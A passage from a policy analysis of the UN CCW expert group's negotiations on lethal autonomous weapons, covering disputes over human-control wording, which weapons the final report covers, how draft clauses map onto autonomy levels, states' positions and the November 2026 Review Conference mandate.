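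Pakistan replied that the new order suggested a machine could control itself. Finland, which accepted the change, soon noted that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort an attack, but said that an autonomous weapon's "self-control" could still do so. China supported a return to the old order.

The next sentence of the chair's proposal, which mattered more than the word order, allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with the law. Norway feared this would mean that a single decision before activation would always be enough. It supported an Irish alternative and added that people must be able to act on their judgement when changing circumstances require them to reassess the attack.

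Under the chair's wording, a commander could send a drone without a radio receiver to hunt troop carriers on a road after concluding that no buses would pass. Norway's wording would also require the commander to have some way to act if the buses started running again, though Norway said this did not mean constant direct control. Singapore replied to the Irish version that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel thought even the chair's sentence went too far, because it might require a human determination for each use.

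The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this view, level 5 can be lawful if the limits set beforehand are strict enough. The adopted report kept the chair's word order.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), quotes the paragraph in full.

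This description covers weapons at levels 4 and 5 but not weapons that always need a person's approval. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before adoption that the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or main function. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its crew approves every strike. The Phalanx probably counts too, because a gun that destroys missiles can also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

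The paragraph excludes attacks on a specific target or group of targets that personnel have determined. The exclusion could cover the swarm sent against a tank formation, but only until the tanks scatter. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation opposed a proposal to also consider the moment of engagement, arguing that what matters is who determines the target. That argument suits a fixed target such as a bridge better than it suits tanks, which can move.

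Sari questions the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" in earlier drafts. The old wording covered a component only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari thinks it could cover much looser networks of sensors and software, whose components change from one attack to the next. Some of those components might then need legal review as parts of a weapon.

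The broader wording has an advantage, because it would probably cover headquarters software that picks targets for ordinary missiles without anyone's approval.

The Geneva text does little about cases where a person approves a target badly. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender has intervened, so the system falls outside the text's characterisation of autonomous weapons unless it can also attack without approval. The December draft included a request for states to reduce automation bias, but only in autonomous weapons. The characterisation would exclude most attacks planned with Maven for the same reason. Existing law still applies to these attacks, but the new text adds nothing on how long a reviewer needs or what the screen should show.

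### Which levels each clause would allow

The December 2025 draft listed prohibitions and then measures for human judgement and control. The table applies the main ones to Sharkey's levels.

| Clause in the December draft | What it would allow |
| --- | --- |
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Any level, if the weapon has some lawful use |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Level 5 in a small, empty area, but probably not for hours over a town |
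| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with narrow exceptions | Any level, as in the first clause |
| A human assesses the legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command | Level 5, if the assessment before launch is good enough |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Level 5 within those limits |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters without a human | Level 5, but not a weapon that gives itself a new mission |
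| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | Level 5 even without a recall, if the weapon can disable itself |
| A defined perimeter and only military objects as targets | Level 5 against tanks or radars, but not against people |

None of these clauses requires a person to approve a target or watch the attack. The clause on deactivation comes closest, but the words "and/or" would let a weapon satisfy it with a self-destruct timer, so a Harpy-like munition could comply even if nobody could contact it after launch. The limit to military objects would have been the strictest because it excludes attacks on soldiers, but the draft presented it as something states "should" do.

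The final report has fewer of these limits. 한겨레21 compared it with the draft of June 2026 and found that it no longer included the ban on weapons with effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. Israel had argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee the weapon's effects before using it. The United States said the clause duplicated another. Austria answered that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

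The ICRC (2026) supports Austria's point about the law, describing the clause as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. If that is right, removing the clause did not make such attacks lawful. But commanders and weapon designers lost the most direct explanation of when a level 5 attack violates that ban.

The chair had already removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, leaving the subject for possible future negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address transfers or the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

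The report also no longer includes a limit on the number of attacks. Denmark welcomed the deletion, and supporters considered the term "scale of operation" sufficient. Norway and Nigeria had good reason to want the limit kept, because it is the only measure in that clause that caps the damage when the target profile is faulty and nobody can intervene.

한겨레21 reports that the clause on mission parameters also disappeared. It may have survived in another form, though, because Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before adoption.

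States also disagree about whether the remaining measures are compulsory. The ICRC considers the measures it listed a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details can vary. Canada and Finland treated the list as possible measures, and Israel wanted to introduce it with "where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's proposed opening because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped delegations reach consensus, but two states could accept it and still give a commander opposite instructions.

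Human Rights Watch criticised the report for narrowing its scope from all international law to the law of war. This change may matter less than it seems. The chair later described the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Norway had said that a similar American proposal would still include human rights law where it applies during a conflict.

### Where each side would draw the line

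The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. These rules could allow the Phalanx and a drone that attacks tanks in a confined desert area. They would ban a sentry gun that picks out soldiers, even if an operator could veto each shot, because they depend more on the target than on the level of human control.

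Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and meaningful human control over the others. In Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign urged states to start negotiating from the Geneva group's text, so it was evidently willing to begin with a text weaker than the treaty it wants.

The United States and Russia both think existing law is sufficient. The United States resists human control as a legal standard, while Russia calls it important for compliance with the law but says each state should choose its form and methods. At a September meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. In practice, neither position sets a minimum level of human control, so a state could use level 5 wherever its own lawyers considered the attack lawful.

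China's position is harder to classify. It told the group that human control should be a core element, which sounds stricter than the American view. But it also wanted to delete the limits on duration and area, and objected that the clause on mission parameters might require constant human control. In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable weapons as, among other things, impossible to terminate once started. Most existing level 5 weapons would probably fall outside that description, because people choose their missions and the weapons stop when they run out of fuel.

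Türkiye supported the final text but said its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said the text permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. A Kargu-2 given an area and a type of target before launch could fit this reading, even at level 5. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

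European governments disagree more about the next step than about the text. The report fell well short of Austria's ambitions. Austria wants a protocol and warned in September that further discussion without negotiations would settle nothing. Switzerland supports a two-tier approach that prohibits some systems and regulates others. France stressed that the text was not a treaty, but it joined Germany, Italy and many other European states in saying they were ready to negotiate. The United Kingdom supported a new mandate but did not ask for a treaty.

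Ukraine, which is fighting a war with many autonomous drones, backed the proposed clauses on human control. It opposed removing the description of control because some actors could exploit the omission. It accepted that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but said states should do it "with our eyes open". Ukraine's position weakens the claim that only states far from a war can accept such rules, although it did not ask for a person to approve every strike.

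### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Of these, 39 were parties to the Convention and three were observers. By the end of the September 2026 session, the total had reached 76 states, including 70 parties, who made up 55% of the Convention's members.

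Stop Killer Robots gave a larger figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference in November. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some may not have committed to a treaty.

Work on autonomous weapons has broader support in the United Nations General Assembly. In November 2025, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution encouraged states to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution the year before.

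These majorities could not decide the outcome in Geneva. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states on 18 November to preserve meaningful human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol, but Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked agreement on a mandate to negotiate one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia also raised procedural objections.

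On 21 November, the conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted.

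Switzerland has a point, because the group's new task is to produce an instrument and not just elements for one. But the undecided legal form will make the drafting harder. A state may accept a strict limit on flying time in a voluntary framework and reject the same limit in a protocol. Negotiators therefore won't know until the end how firm their agreement on any clause is. States that oppose a treaty can also use the uncertainty to seek weaker wording now and still refuse a protocol in 2028.

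If consensus fails again, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did on landmines, or ask the General Assembly to start a process in which a majority can decide. Russia has already called discussions in other forums counterproductive. Such a treaty could include a ban on autonomous attacks against people, which has little chance of consensus in Geneva, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.
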